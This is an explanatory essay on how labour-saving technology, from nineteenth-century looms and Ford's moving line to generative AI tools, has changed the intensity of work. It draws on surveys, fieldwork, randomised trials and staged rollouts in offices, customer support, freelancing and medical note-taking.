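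Workers had fought for the shorter day, and the inspectors thought it had done them good. But the inspectors also warned that the faster pace was damaging workers' health. One suggested that the "exhausting state of excitement" needed to mind fast machinery helped explain the high death rate from lung disease, although dust seems a more likely cause. Marx expected the strain to force another cut in hours, and Parliament did shorten the textile week again in 1874, to 56½ hours.

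### The stretch-out, from Lowell to the Carolinas

American mill workers called it the "stretch-out" when firms gave each person more machines to tend. An early case was in Lowell, Massachusetts, where in 1842 the textile firms assigned each weaver three looms instead of two. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, shows that much of this change came from learning rather than a heavier workload. Before 1842 most Lowell weavers were literate young women from New England farms who stayed for a short time, and a third loom would have lost the firms money. Afterwards the firms hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and others who could not read. These workers learned more slowly but stayed longer, so the firms had more time to benefit from their skill.

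A model of weaving in Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, makes it easier to see how skill and effort can be confused. A loom stops when its bobbin runs out or a thread breaks, and it stands idle until the weaver restarts it. In the simplest case, each loom runs for $M$ minutes between stops, the weaver needs $T$ minutes to restart it, and she staggers her $k$ looms so that no two stop together. The share of her time that she spends restarting looms is then

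$$\frac{kT}{M+T}$$

Suppose a loom runs for five minutes between stops.

| Looms | Time to restart one | Share of the weaver's time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 seconds | 33% |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 50% |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 35% |

A third loom increases a weaver's work by half if she is no quicker than before, but adds almost none if she has learned to restart a loom in 40 seconds. Skill varied widely, and a beginner might keep a loom running only 20% of the time because she was slow, made mistakes and noticed faults late. By 1902 an American weaver produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver in 1802, and tended seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom. Bessen finds that better technique, in a broad sense, explains almost all of that growth, and that much of the labour saving came from what weavers learned rather than from the inventions.

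Looms per weaver is therefore a poor measure of effort, though the stretch-out could still have made the work harder. Threads break at random, so several looms can stop at once, and the more looms a weaver has, the more often she has to rush between them. The mills also chose to fill the time that skilled weavers saved with more looms. In 1846 one Lowell company planned to give weavers a fourth loom and cut their rate per piece. The weavers pledged not to take on the extra loom unless the rate stayed the same, and the company gave way. The women of Lowell also petitioned the Massachusetts legislature for a ten-hour day, without success.

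In the southern states in the 1920s, automatic looms that changed their own bobbins had removed one of the weaver's most frequent jobs, so she had less to learn and a mill could reasonably give her many more looms. But weavers had more to resent, because managers and outside efficiency experts, often with stopwatches, now decided how many looms each would run, and many mills cut pay at the same time. The Loray mill in Gastonia, North Carolina, cut wages and reduced its workforce from about 3,500 to 2,200. If output held steady, as the company intended, each remaining worker had to produce 59% more. In 1929 workers struck there, at Marion in the same state, and at Elizabethton in Tennessee. People were killed in the Gastonia and Marion strikes, and both strikes failed. In South Carolina, workers walked out at many mills with little help from any union, and some got the new workloads withdrawn.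 A committee of the state's legislature investigated and blamed the mills for giving people more work than they could do.

In July 1933, a federal code introduced under the New Deal limited the working week in cotton textiles to 40 hours and set a minimum wage. Many mills responded by assigning more machines to each worker. Thousands of mill hands wrote to Washington to complain, but the board that handled their complaints gave them little help. In September 1934, around 400,000 textile workers across the country went on strike, with an end to the stretch-out among their main demands. The strike collapsed after three weeks, and many mills refused to take strikers back. This episode fits Marx's argument better than his own figures do, because the extra machines came after the law had shortened the week.

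### Ford's moving line

A weaver with too many looms could still choose which one to go to next. Henry Ford's engineers took that kind of choice away from car workers at his Highland Park factory, near Detroit, in 1913. They pulled each chassis past a row of men who stood still and did one small job each, whereas teams had previously walked from car to car. By the spring of 1914, the labour needed to assemble a chassis had fallen from about twelve and a half hours to just over an hour and a half. The men could not have been working eight times as hard, so most of the saving came from cutting out walking, carrying and waiting, which had also given them time to catch their breath.

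The engineers set the speed by trial and error. In his memoir *My Life and Work*, Ford recalled that they first ran the line for one engine part at 60 inches a minute, which was too fast, then at 18, which was too slow, and settled on 44. He wanted each man to have "every second necessary but not a single unnecessary second". Horner's mill owners had also searched for the limit on speed, but they couldn't apply it to every movement of every worker.

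Many of Ford's workers responded by quitting. In 1913 the company had to hire more than 52,000 people to keep a workforce of about 14,000, an annual turnover of around 370%. In January 1914 it announced the five-dollar day, more than double the usual daily pay of about $2.34, and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. About half of the five dollars was officially a share of profits, which the company paid only to workers who satisfied its inspectors that they lived soberly and thriftily. Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915.

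The economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers examined Ford's five-dollar day as a test of the efficiency-wage theory. The queues of applicants outside the gates and the sharp drop in absence and dismissals support the theory, but the 1914 recession would have made people want to keep their jobs anyway. Ford raised pay without slowing the pace of work. Soon after the announcement, one worker's wife wrote to Henry Ford that her husband came home too worn out to eat his supper. She called the five dollars a blessing and said the men earned it.

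Ford's wage premium shrank with wartime inflation and as other employers raised their pay. By the 1920s, its plants were notorious for speedup. Line speed was also a leading grievance when workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37. The strike won recognition for their union, which could then take complaints about speed to management.

### Computers and effort in Britain and Europe

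Most jobs in offices, schools and hospitals have no assembly line to speed up, so researchers have to ask people how hard they work. Britain has the longest run of comparable answers. Green, Felstead and colleagues, in *Work Intensity in Britain*, explain that people's memories of how hard they used to work are unreliable. Their surveys therefore put the same questions to a new random sample every few years: whether the job requires very hard work, how often it means working at very high speed, and how often it means working to tight deadlines. The share who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose from 32% in 1992 to 46% in 2017. Most measures rose quickly in the early 1990s, stayed flat for almost a decade, then rose moderately. The trend occurred within industries and occupations, so the shift from manufacturing to services does not explain it.

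Green (2002), in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?*, used a 1998 survey of British workplaces to look for the causes. Managers at 1,934 workplaces reported how effort had changed over five years, and 40% said it had gone up a lot. Where a workers' representative also answered, 61% of the representatives said the same. Green related the managers' answers to other changes at their workplaces. He estimated how many managers would have reported a large rise if no workplace had brought in new technology, reorganised work or made staff more flexible between tasks.

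| | Small workplaces | Large workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Managers reporting that effort rose a lot | 40% | 44% |
| Without new technology, reorganisation or flexibility | 23% | 26% |
| Without new schemes for staff involvement and performance pay | 32% | 43% |

The technical and organisational changes raised effort more than any other factor. One of the main ways they did this was by having workers move between tasks, which made their jobs broader. One factory that Green cites had a light at each workstation. A green light meant the worker had time to spare, a red light stopped the line, and managers liked to see amber, which meant the worker was close to full capacity.

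The estimates are less reliable than they look. The survey relied on the kind of recollection that Green and his co-authors later warned against, and managers and workers' representatives at the same workplace agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. But the industries where managers reported the largest rises were mostly the ones where separate surveys of workers had also found the largest rises. The survey also had no question about what kind of technology a workplace had introduced. And a struggling firm might buy new equipment and drive its staff harder because it is struggling, in which case the estimates would wrongly attribute the harder work to the equipment.

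In a study of European countries, *Working on the Chain Gang?*, Green and McIntosh (2001) found higher effort in jobs that used computers more often and in those more exposed to competition. During the 1990s effort rose in many European countries, fastest in Britain and hardly at all in western Germany, Denmark and Greece. It rose faster in countries where union membership had fallen most. Within Britain, however, Green found that the declining role of collective bargaining explained almost none of the rise between 1993 and 1998. This is compatible with the European pattern because British unions had already lost much of their power by 1993, and only 5% of workplaces reported a further decline.

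The sociologist Brendan Burchell has used timing to link computers with work intensity. Between 1995 and 2005, work intensity rose in every EU country he compared except Britain, where the intensity employees reported fell. In the University of Cambridge's *early adoption of PCs led to a rise in work intensity*, he points out that Britons had taken up computers five to ten years before other Europeans. On this account, Britain went through the speedup early and the rest of Europe followed. But the explanation rests on the timing of one country, and work intensity in Britain started to rise again after 2006.

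Work can intensify without computers. In the British surveys from 2001 to 2017, 46% of people in jobs where a computer was essential said they had to work very hard, compared with 39% of others, but the two groups were almost equally likely to work at very high speed. Schoolteachers reported the highest effort of all, at 83%, rising to 92% by 2017. The share of nurses who often or always came home exhausted rose from 25% in the 1990s to 73% in the 2010s. Green and colleagues attribute this to more patients on the wards, more children in the classrooms and more paperwork, without a matching increase in staff. Private-sector workers seem to have quietly resisted. The share who said they put in a lot of effort beyond what the job required fell by seven percentage points between 2012 and 2017, to 63%, while the effort their jobs required rose.

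Since then the British trend has reversed. Green, Davies and colleagues report in *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?* that in 1992, 21% of men spent three quarters or more of their working time at high speed. By 2017 the figure had reached 44%, but in 2024 it was down to 37%. The overall intensity index for both sexes is back at its 2006 level, still well above 1992. Employers kept using computers after 2017, so more computing cannot always mean more effort. Part of the fall could be due to a change in who answered, because the response rate dropped from 50% to 32% and the busiest people may be the hardest to interview. The latest interviews took place in late 2023 and 2024, when few employers had reorganised work around generative AI.

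### Robots in warehouses

Injury records can sometimes show whether a machine has made a job easier in one way and harder in another, which surveys cannot easily do. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots, where workers pick goods off shelves to fill customers' orders. At the sites with robots, machines do much of the heavy lifting and replace many of the long walks. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) reports that severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls that keep people off work, were 40% lower at these sites. Less severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain that often lead to lighter duties, were 77% higher.

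The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers to find out why. People at the robotic sites said their work was "not physically exhausting" and better than at the older warehouses. They also said it was far more repetitive and had much higher targets, with some expected to pick two to three times as many items per hour. Some said they had burned out, while others had learned to "zone out". The robots removed the walk between shelves, which had been tiring but had also rested workers' arms and shoulders, and Amazon filled the time with more picking.

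The increase in minor injuries was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when orders surge. This suggests that a faster pace of work contributed, because the robots are the same all year. But workers also put in longer hours at peak times, which could explain the pattern too. Amazon also did not choose at random which warehouses to automate. Robotic sites may be newer, larger or busier, and may handle different goods.

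The robots' overall effect on warehouse safety depends on how common each kind of injury was to begin with. If the traditional sites had equal numbers of each, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in minor ones would raise the total by almost a fifth. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as minor ones. An employer that tracks only lost workdays would consider the robots a success in either case. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* suggests that the harm may come from how Amazon introduced the robots. It cites Thomas Kochan of MIT, who argues that firms should design the technology and the work together, instead of choosing the machines first and considering the workers later.

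### The shorter week

But the working week also became much shorter, which is one of the largest improvements in working life. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that full-time American production workers worked about 62 hours a week in 1870, 48 in 1929 and 43 in 2000. In Britain, the week fell from about 57 hours in 1870 to 47 in 1929. Machines made this possible by raising output per hour so much that people could work less and still live better. Effort per hour would have had to rise by 44% between 1870 and 2000 to keep an American worker's total weekly effort the same. No survey goes back far enough to rule that out, but few people today would prefer a 62-hour week in a 19th-century mill to a job in an office or a modern factory.

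Rising incomes made people want more free time, as the income effect predicts. The economic historian Robert Whaples found that higher wages and scarce labour did more than unions or state laws to shorten the American manufacturing week between 1909 and 1919, when hours fell quickly. But income can't be the whole explanation, because real hourly pay in the United States roughly doubled in the quarter century after the Second World War while the factory week stayed close to 40 hours.

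Unions help to explain why working hours fell in bursts. In Britain, the normal working week shortened mainly in the early 1870s, 1919–20, the late 1940s and the 1960s, when jobs were plentiful and unions could bargain hard. It barely changed in between, although incomes grew in many of those years. A single worker can rarely persuade a factory to close an hour earlier, so even workers who all want a shorter day need some way to ask for it together.

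Laws on working hours did most for workers with little bargaining power, and often secured gains that other workers had already won. The early British factory acts protected children first and then women, and men's hours fell too because the mills could not run without the women and children. Parliament set no general limit on the hours of adult men until 1998. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 phased in a 40-hour standard week, with extra pay for overtime. The Depression had already pushed the average factory week below 40 hours, so the act's main effect was to discourage employers from returning to the old hours when orders recovered.

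Work can also become more intense while hours get shorter. British weekly hours, including unpaid overtime, fell from the mid-1990s to a record low in 2009. While intensity held steady, fewer people came home exhausted, and among women the share fell by about five percentage points. When intensity began to rise again and hours stopped falling, exhaustion increased. Long weeks have still become rarer, with the share of British men working no more than 48 hours rising from 78% in 2006 to 86% in 2024.

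### What separated speedup from relief

A limit on hours protects workers' evenings, but whoever controls the pace of work can still change it. The Preston weavers and the southern mill hands both had their hours cut, ninety years apart. At Preston, Gardner left the looms as they were, so the weavers decided how to make up the lost hour. Because the rate per piece stayed the same, they kept their wages and went home earlier. In the South, managers made up the lost hours by assigning workers more machines.

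Workers who have some control over their pace can still be given too much work. A teacher has far more control from minute to minute than a worker on Ford's assembly line had, but cannot reduce the size of the class. In such jobs the pace depends on staffing, and a tool that saves time eases the work only if the employer doesn't respond by adding pupils, patients or cases.

Scarce labour helped American workers win shorter hours in the years up to 1919, and plentiful labour hurt them in the 1930s. But even employers who badly needed to keep their workers rarely slowed the work down. When men quit Ford in 1913, the company responded by raising pay and shortening the working day by an hour. In Britain, work became more intense between 2012 and 2017 even though unemployment fell by almost half. One reason may be that effort is harder to write into an agreement and check than pay or hours.

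The exceptions are mostly jobs with a countable workload. The Lowell weavers could refuse a fourth loom because everyone could see how many looms a weaver had. Car workers could argue about the speed of the line, teachers' unions can bargain over class sizes, and some American states now regulate warehouse quotas. People who write, check or make decisions for a living have no such unit to count, so they find it much harder to show that an employer has asked for more.

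## Observation and interviews in workplaces that use AI

The intensity of office work is hard to count, so some researchers have watched people use AI at work and interviewed them about it. The best-known study of this kind is by Aruna Ranganathan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student there. They described their early results in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026.

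### Eight months at a technology company

From April to December 2025, Ranganathan and Ye studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, a summary of their article. In an interview with Laura Counts for Berkeley's business school, Ye said she attended meetings, joined everyday conversations and watched how people moved between tasks. She also held more than 40 interviews across departments, asking people to describe their work and what had changed since AI arrived. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

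Many people's jobs became broader. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Some of this work used to be done by colleagues, and some would not have been attempted before. People often tried a task just to see whether they could do it, and then kept doing it. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* quotes the researchers as saying that employees absorbed work that "might previously have justified additional help or headcount". A company can therefore avoid hiring even if no manager decides on a hiring freeze.

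The new coders also made more work for the engineers, who had to correct and coach them. Many of the new coders were "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code.

People also worked through what used to be pauses in their day. They sent prompts at lunch, during meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent one last request before leaving their desks so the tool could work while they were away. Others sent prompts in the evening or early morning, when they had an idea. They rarely thought of this as extra work, partly because typing to a chatbot feels like chatting.

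Finally, people kept several tasks going at once. A programmer might write code by hand while an AI tool wrote another version, or run several agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Because AI could work in the background, some people revived jobs they had put off for years. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that people felt they had a "partner" but constantly switched attention, checked the tool's output and accumulated unfinished tasks. Willison recognised the experience. He often runs two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but after an hour or two he has almost no mental energy left for the day.

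Ye describes all three changes as forms of intensification, but they affect different parts of a job. Sending prompts at lunch and doing several tasks at once raise effort per hour. A designer who writes code has a broader job, which may or may not be harder. Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day", which doesn't necessarily mean they worked more hours in total. Someone who sends prompts at nine in the evening may have stopped at three to collect a child from school.

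Ye thinks these habits can form a vicious cycle. AI lets people do more, so they produce more. Colleagues and managers get used to the higher output and come to expect it, so people have to take on still more to stand out or keep up. The cycle is hard to notice because each step can feel good. When people described using the tools, they told Ye about momentum and new abilities, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off.

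This resembles the ratchet effect, except that people at this company did not hold back to avoid a harder target. They did the extra work, often without being asked. Their behaviour fits well with Green's idea that technology fills the gaps in the day and Gans's idea that people spend extra time on tasks they enjoy. Fear may still have played a part, since people could choose whether to use the tools but may have had to keep up with colleagues who did.

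### How far one company's experience goes

Watching people work is a good way to find out how their work becomes more intense. A survey might show that AI users have busier days, but an observer can see someone start an AI task two minutes before a meeting and check on it during the meeting. To learn how common this is, researchers need a representative survey or records from many workplaces.

Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened to the same people without AI. A company of 200 people might get busier because it is growing or in trouble. They also had to rely partly on people's memories of work before AI, the kind of evidence that Green and his colleagues warned against. The evidence on evenings must come largely from what people said, because an observer in the office can see what they do at lunch but not at home.

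The company was also unusual because its staff had broad access to AI tools and jobs in which those tools were useful. Gizmodo suggests that people at a start-up may accept exhausting hours in return for shares that could make them rich, while a hospital receptionist or a school administrator has no such reason to welcome extra work. Ranganathan and Ye described their research as in progress and do not appear to have published a full paper by early December 2026. A full paper could show how many employees fitted each pattern and whether anyone's work got easier. Ye's warnings about poor judgement and more errors describe possible consequences rather than results of the research.

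Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found some of the same changes among its own staff (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Engineers who normally worked on the hidden parts of a program were building the screens that users see, and one researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to test different ideas. On average, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, about 16% of the total was new by these estimates.

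Anthropic could not tell whether its staff spent the time they saved on more engineering, on checking Claude's output or on life outside work. The staff also estimated that 44% of what they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Someone who gives a dull job to a machine and takes on an interesting one may be just as busy but happier. Anthropic was also studying its own product and relying on its own employees' accounts.

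Other workers keep the time they save. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, one executive found that employees did not want to reveal how much time AI was saving them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. The ratchet theory predicts this behavior, which is almost the opposite of what Ye saw.

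Such cases seem to be rare in the interviews. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% benefited employees directly and 1% gave them more rest. The last figure is probably too low, because employees who hide their free time from their employer have little reason to reveal it to an interviewer from the company that sold the employer the software.

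### Checking, correcting and reading

AI can save one person time but take up more of someone else's. Huxiu describes what people in the Anthropic interviews called "Claude grenades", long pieces of AI-written text that a heavy user sends to colleagues. One IT team received seven pages of instructions. Other users had Claude write emails to the whole company, until a colleague announced that he wasn't going to read them.

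Suppose an employee saves 20 minutes by having AI write an email to 50 people, but the email is so long that each of them needs an extra minute to read it. The company loses 30 minutes overall, but an interviewer who met only the sender would record a time saving. The engineers who corrected their colleagues' code at the company Ye observed, like the 50 readers, spent extra time because of someone else's use of AI.

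The amount of material to check has grown since Ye's fieldwork. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, an activity Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Few companies use AI this heavily, but at those that do, staff have to either read more of what the agents produce or accept more of it unchecked.

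Software professionals also describe checking AI output as a burden. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) analysed written survey answers from 121 of them in 26 countries. "Technostress" is the strain of using and adapting to new technology. When asked about difficult experiences with AI, 59 people described additional work or greater demands. One said that reviewing AI code full of subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch. Another said that managers now thought everything could be finished much faster and were handing out "more work to do in less time".

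Checking reduces the time a tool saves, but it doesn't by itself force anyone to work faster. A person who spends two hours reviewing code instead of writing it may have the same workload as before, though some participants found reviewing more exhausting. But if managers have already raised their expectations as though checking took no time, workers have to do it during breaks or in the evening.

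Another 13 people reported no difficult experience, and some of them said AI had made their work easier. One person had used it for continuous log analysis, which cut out a lot of manual work. The question asked for an experience in which AI had made work "more difficult, frustrating, overwhelming, or stressful", so even people who like the tools had reason to recall a bad experience. The answers therefore don't show that AI makes work harder for about half of software professionals and easier for at most a tenth. When asked about their careers, 29 of the 121 saw AI as an opportunity rather than a threat.

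*The Fast and Spurious* (2025), another study of software developers, also gathered mixed answers. One developer had "fewer mundane tasks, more focus time". Another could "move mountains of work" with AI but was losing passion for the craft. Some said managers expected them to deliver more, and faster, especially where people overestimated what AI could do.

De Souza Santos and colleagues found no theme of AI intruding on personal time, whereas Ye's interviewees mentioned prompting AI in the evening. The difference may be real, since the participants came from many kinds of employer. But none of the survey's three open questions was directly about evenings, and Ye's interviewees rarely regarded a quick prompt as work. People who don't think of it as work are unlikely to mention it in a survey, but may well bring it up when an interviewer goes through their day step by step.

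### Managers who raise expectations first

The people Ye observed often took on extra work without being asked, but developers at a large software company that was heavily promoting AI felt more pressure from management. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of developers there for *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*. Each pair worked on the same team, at the same level and in the same programming language, but one member used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, far more than the other. In April and May 2025 the typical frequent user had it running on 33 days, and the typical infrequent user on 5.5. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first, then asked the teammate how to get round the obstacles the first had described.

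Many developers said that managers expected faster work simply because the tools were available. One frequent user believed that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools had made people more productive. Tighter deadlines left less time to learn the tools, so developers went back to the methods they knew and missed the time savings their managers expected. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox".

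Training could add to the problem. In some weeks, one developer had more than ten meetings about learning AI on the calendar and was tempted to skip them all.

Managers here raised their expectations before anyone had shown they could meet them, whereas in the usual ratchet effect they do so after workers produce more. Suppose a manager asks two developers for 20% more output in the same hours. One has learned to use AI well enough to do each task in a sixth less time, and can meet the target without working harder. The other is still learning and has not yet saved any time, so has to put in 20% more effort.

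The paired interviews are good evidence on why teammates use AI differently, but weaker evidence on the effect of pressure. Each pair had the same manager and similar deadlines, so comparing them can't show what would happen if the deadlines were looser. For that, Miller and colleagues rely on what the developers told them. Some people found time to learn despite the pressure. One set aside a whole day to explore the tool, while a teammate stuck to uses that others had already tested. The usage records covered only Copilot, so a heavy user of another AI tool could count as an infrequent user.

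Most of the researchers were employees or interns at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They wanted to know why developers weren't getting more out of the tools, so they treated pressure mainly as an obstacle to productivity. Their approach would count it as a success if a developer met the new deadlines by working through lunch.

### Freelancers and falling prices

A client who pays a freelancer less per job can have much the same effect as a manager who raises an employee's targets. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 who did design, programming, marketing and writing for clients they found on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Of the 30, 21 said they used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both.

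Hasan calls their situation the "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to avoid being replaced by it, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of work falls as it gets quicker. Most of those who saw AI replacing freelancers expected it to replace others, such as beginners, people who did only basic tasks, or people in other fields.

One man, whom Hasan calls Sajjad Hossain, had belonged to a community of freelancers with an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. That rule had collapsed, and people were charging one, two or three dollars. Like the translator whose rate per word fell, designers who charge two dollars a logo need AI to cut the time per logo by 60% to earn as much per hour as they did at five. Hossain blamed the lower prices first on inexperienced newcomers who underbid, then on AI and websites that offer ready-made designs.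 He had moved from graphic design to academic writing.

Prices can also fall before AI has done any of the work. When Israt Jahan, who works in online marketing, asked a client why they were offering less for a project, the client said, "I can do this with AI, too." The offer was lower whether or not the client was right. Other clients use AI for the easy part and pay for the rest. One web developer described clients who built 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, got stuck and needed a fairly senior developer to finish it. That developer's work becomes harder on average, because AI has already done the simple parts.

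These numbers are weak evidence because only three people described pressure on prices directly, none said that using AI had lowered their own prices, and 25 of the 30 were students. The interviews also don't establish that anyone worked harder. A freelancer who loses clients has less work and less money, which is closer to losing a job than to having a more intense one. Freelancers who stay in the market also have to learn new tools in unpaid time. Ten people said AI had forced them to change or update their skills.

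### Proposed remedies

Ranganathan and Ye want organisations to develop an "AI practice", shared habits that govern when people use AI, when they stop, and how far their jobs should grow. Before a major decision, a team would pause to hear a counterargument or check that the choice serves its goals. It would save up non-urgent updates and protect time for concentration, so that people don't react to every piece of AI output as it arrives. It would also set aside time for people to talk to one another. The proposal is based on what Ranganathan and Ye observed, and they have not reported trying it out.

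Their plan suits people who overload themselves because starting another task is so easy. It would do less for developers whose managers have shortened deadlines, because an hour of protected time only postpones work unless someone also reduces it. Miller and colleagues' recommendations include a temporary break from expectations about output and "AI Fridays" for experimenting with the tools. The break is more important, because it gives people time to learn that they don't have to make up later.

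Freelancers have nobody to ask for such a break. The five-dollar rule was their attempt to limit the pressure, and it resembled the Lowell weavers' pledge not to take on a fourth loom at a lower rate. But the weavers dealt with one company and could see who was keeping the pledge, while a client on a global platform can hire someone who has never heard of the rule.

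## Trials and staged rollouts: office software, customer support and medical notes

Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group. A randomised trial creates one by giving the tool to some workers by lottery while their colleagues work without it. When an employer introduces a tool in stages, researchers often use difference-in-differences instead, subtracting the change among people without the tool from the change among people with it. Most of these studies aimed to measure time savings, and few recorded what workers did with the time they saved, although some of their figures give clues.

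### Less email, the same meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm picked employees for the study, and a random half of them received a licence, usually for six months. Nobody had to use it. Microsoft's programs recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents.

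| Hours a week | Before the trial | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside usual working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Teams video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Word (people who regularly used it) | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |

The changes in meeting time and Word time are too small to distinguish from zero.

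The effect of a licence is the difference between everyone who won the lottery and everyone who lost it, whether or not they used the tool. Economists call this the intent-to-treat effect, and it is what an employer should expect from buying licences for a whole department. Many people with a licence hardly touched it, and the median holder used Copilot in 39% of weeks. The last column estimates the effect on people who became regular users because they got a licence, with regular use meaning at least half of the weeks. Comparing keen users directly with everyone else would be misleading, since keen users may have been changing their habits anyway. Dillon and colleagues instead assume that the licence saved time only by creating regular users, which amounts to this division:

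$$\text{effect of regular use} = \frac{\text{effect of a licence}}{\text{extra share of regular users}} \approx \frac{-1.29}{0.36} \approx -3.6$$

Their two estimates imply the 0.36 share. If occasional users also saved time, the division attributes their savings to the regular users, and 3.6 hours is too high.

The trial's measure of email time probably inflates the saving as well. It treated an email session as continuing until the worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another message. If someone opened one email at 10:00 and another at 10:12, and worked on a budget in between, all twelve minutes counted as email time. Regular Copilot users opened about 21 fewer emails a week and handled them in fewer sessions, so some of the email time they appear to have saved may have been spent on other work. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe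 and colleagues, 2025), counted only the time people spent reading messages, which fell by about half an hour a week among users, from just under three hours. This measure leaves out time spent writing replies, so the true saving probably lies between the two estimates.

Workers did not spend the saved time in meetings or Word, and they replied to about as many email conversations as before. They gained nearly four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but the trial defined this only as time without email, so it could have been work or rest. The trial did not measure total working time, because Microsoft could see only activity in its own programs. The best clue about hours is email outside the usual working day, which fell by 18 minutes a week for people with a licence and by 50 minutes for regular users. This is evidence against longer evenings of work, though the email figures do not include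 evening chatbot prompts like those Ye heard about.

### More customers in the same shift

Customer support has a queue, so it is easier to see where the saved time goes. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 text-chat support agents at a business software company. Before ChatGPT existed, the company began a staged rollout of an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour, as Dillon and colleagues note. An agent who used to resolve 16 issues in an eight-hour shift would now resolve about 18.

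Some of this gain may have come from harder work. Chats became shorter, and agents handled more of them per hour and resolved a slightly larger share. A shorter chat need not be more tiring if the software supplies the answer. But agents could have several chats open at once, and handling more at the same time is the kind of overlap that the TUC counts as intensity. The company's records did not include how tired agents were at the end of a shift.

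The indirect evidence suggests less strain. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and the first version of the study, in 2023, found that fewer agents quit, especially among newer staff. Newer agents also gained the most speed, so the tool may have spared them the stress of not knowing what to say. But the evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on speed, because researchers can time the same agent before and after the tool arrives but have to compare different agents to study quitting.

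The most experienced agents gained very little, so a higher target for everyone would have been hardest on them. The study does not report that the company set one.

### Medical scribes in randomised trials

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Doctors often finish their notes in the evening, so a good scribe could make their day shorter and less tiring. Hospitals' record systems log the time spent on notes, and standard questionnaires measure exhaustion, so medical note-taking is the best-measured use of generative AI at work.

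In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or DAX Copilot, or to no scribe for two months. Time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the group without a scribe, while DAX made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while physicians without a scribe went from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. Nabla users therefore cut 23 seconds more per note than the group without a scribe, or less than eight minutes over a day with 20 patients. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, which lowers the average saving.

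Exhaustion fell more than the time savings would suggest. On a scale from 0 to 4, it fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the control group, although the Nabla figure could be due to chance. DAX therefore reduced exhaustion at least as much as Nabla, even though only Nabla saved a measurable amount of time. Perhaps it is easier to listen to a patient without typing or memorizing details, even if the note takes just as long. But physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who were pleased to get one may have rated their work more favorably. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm these results.

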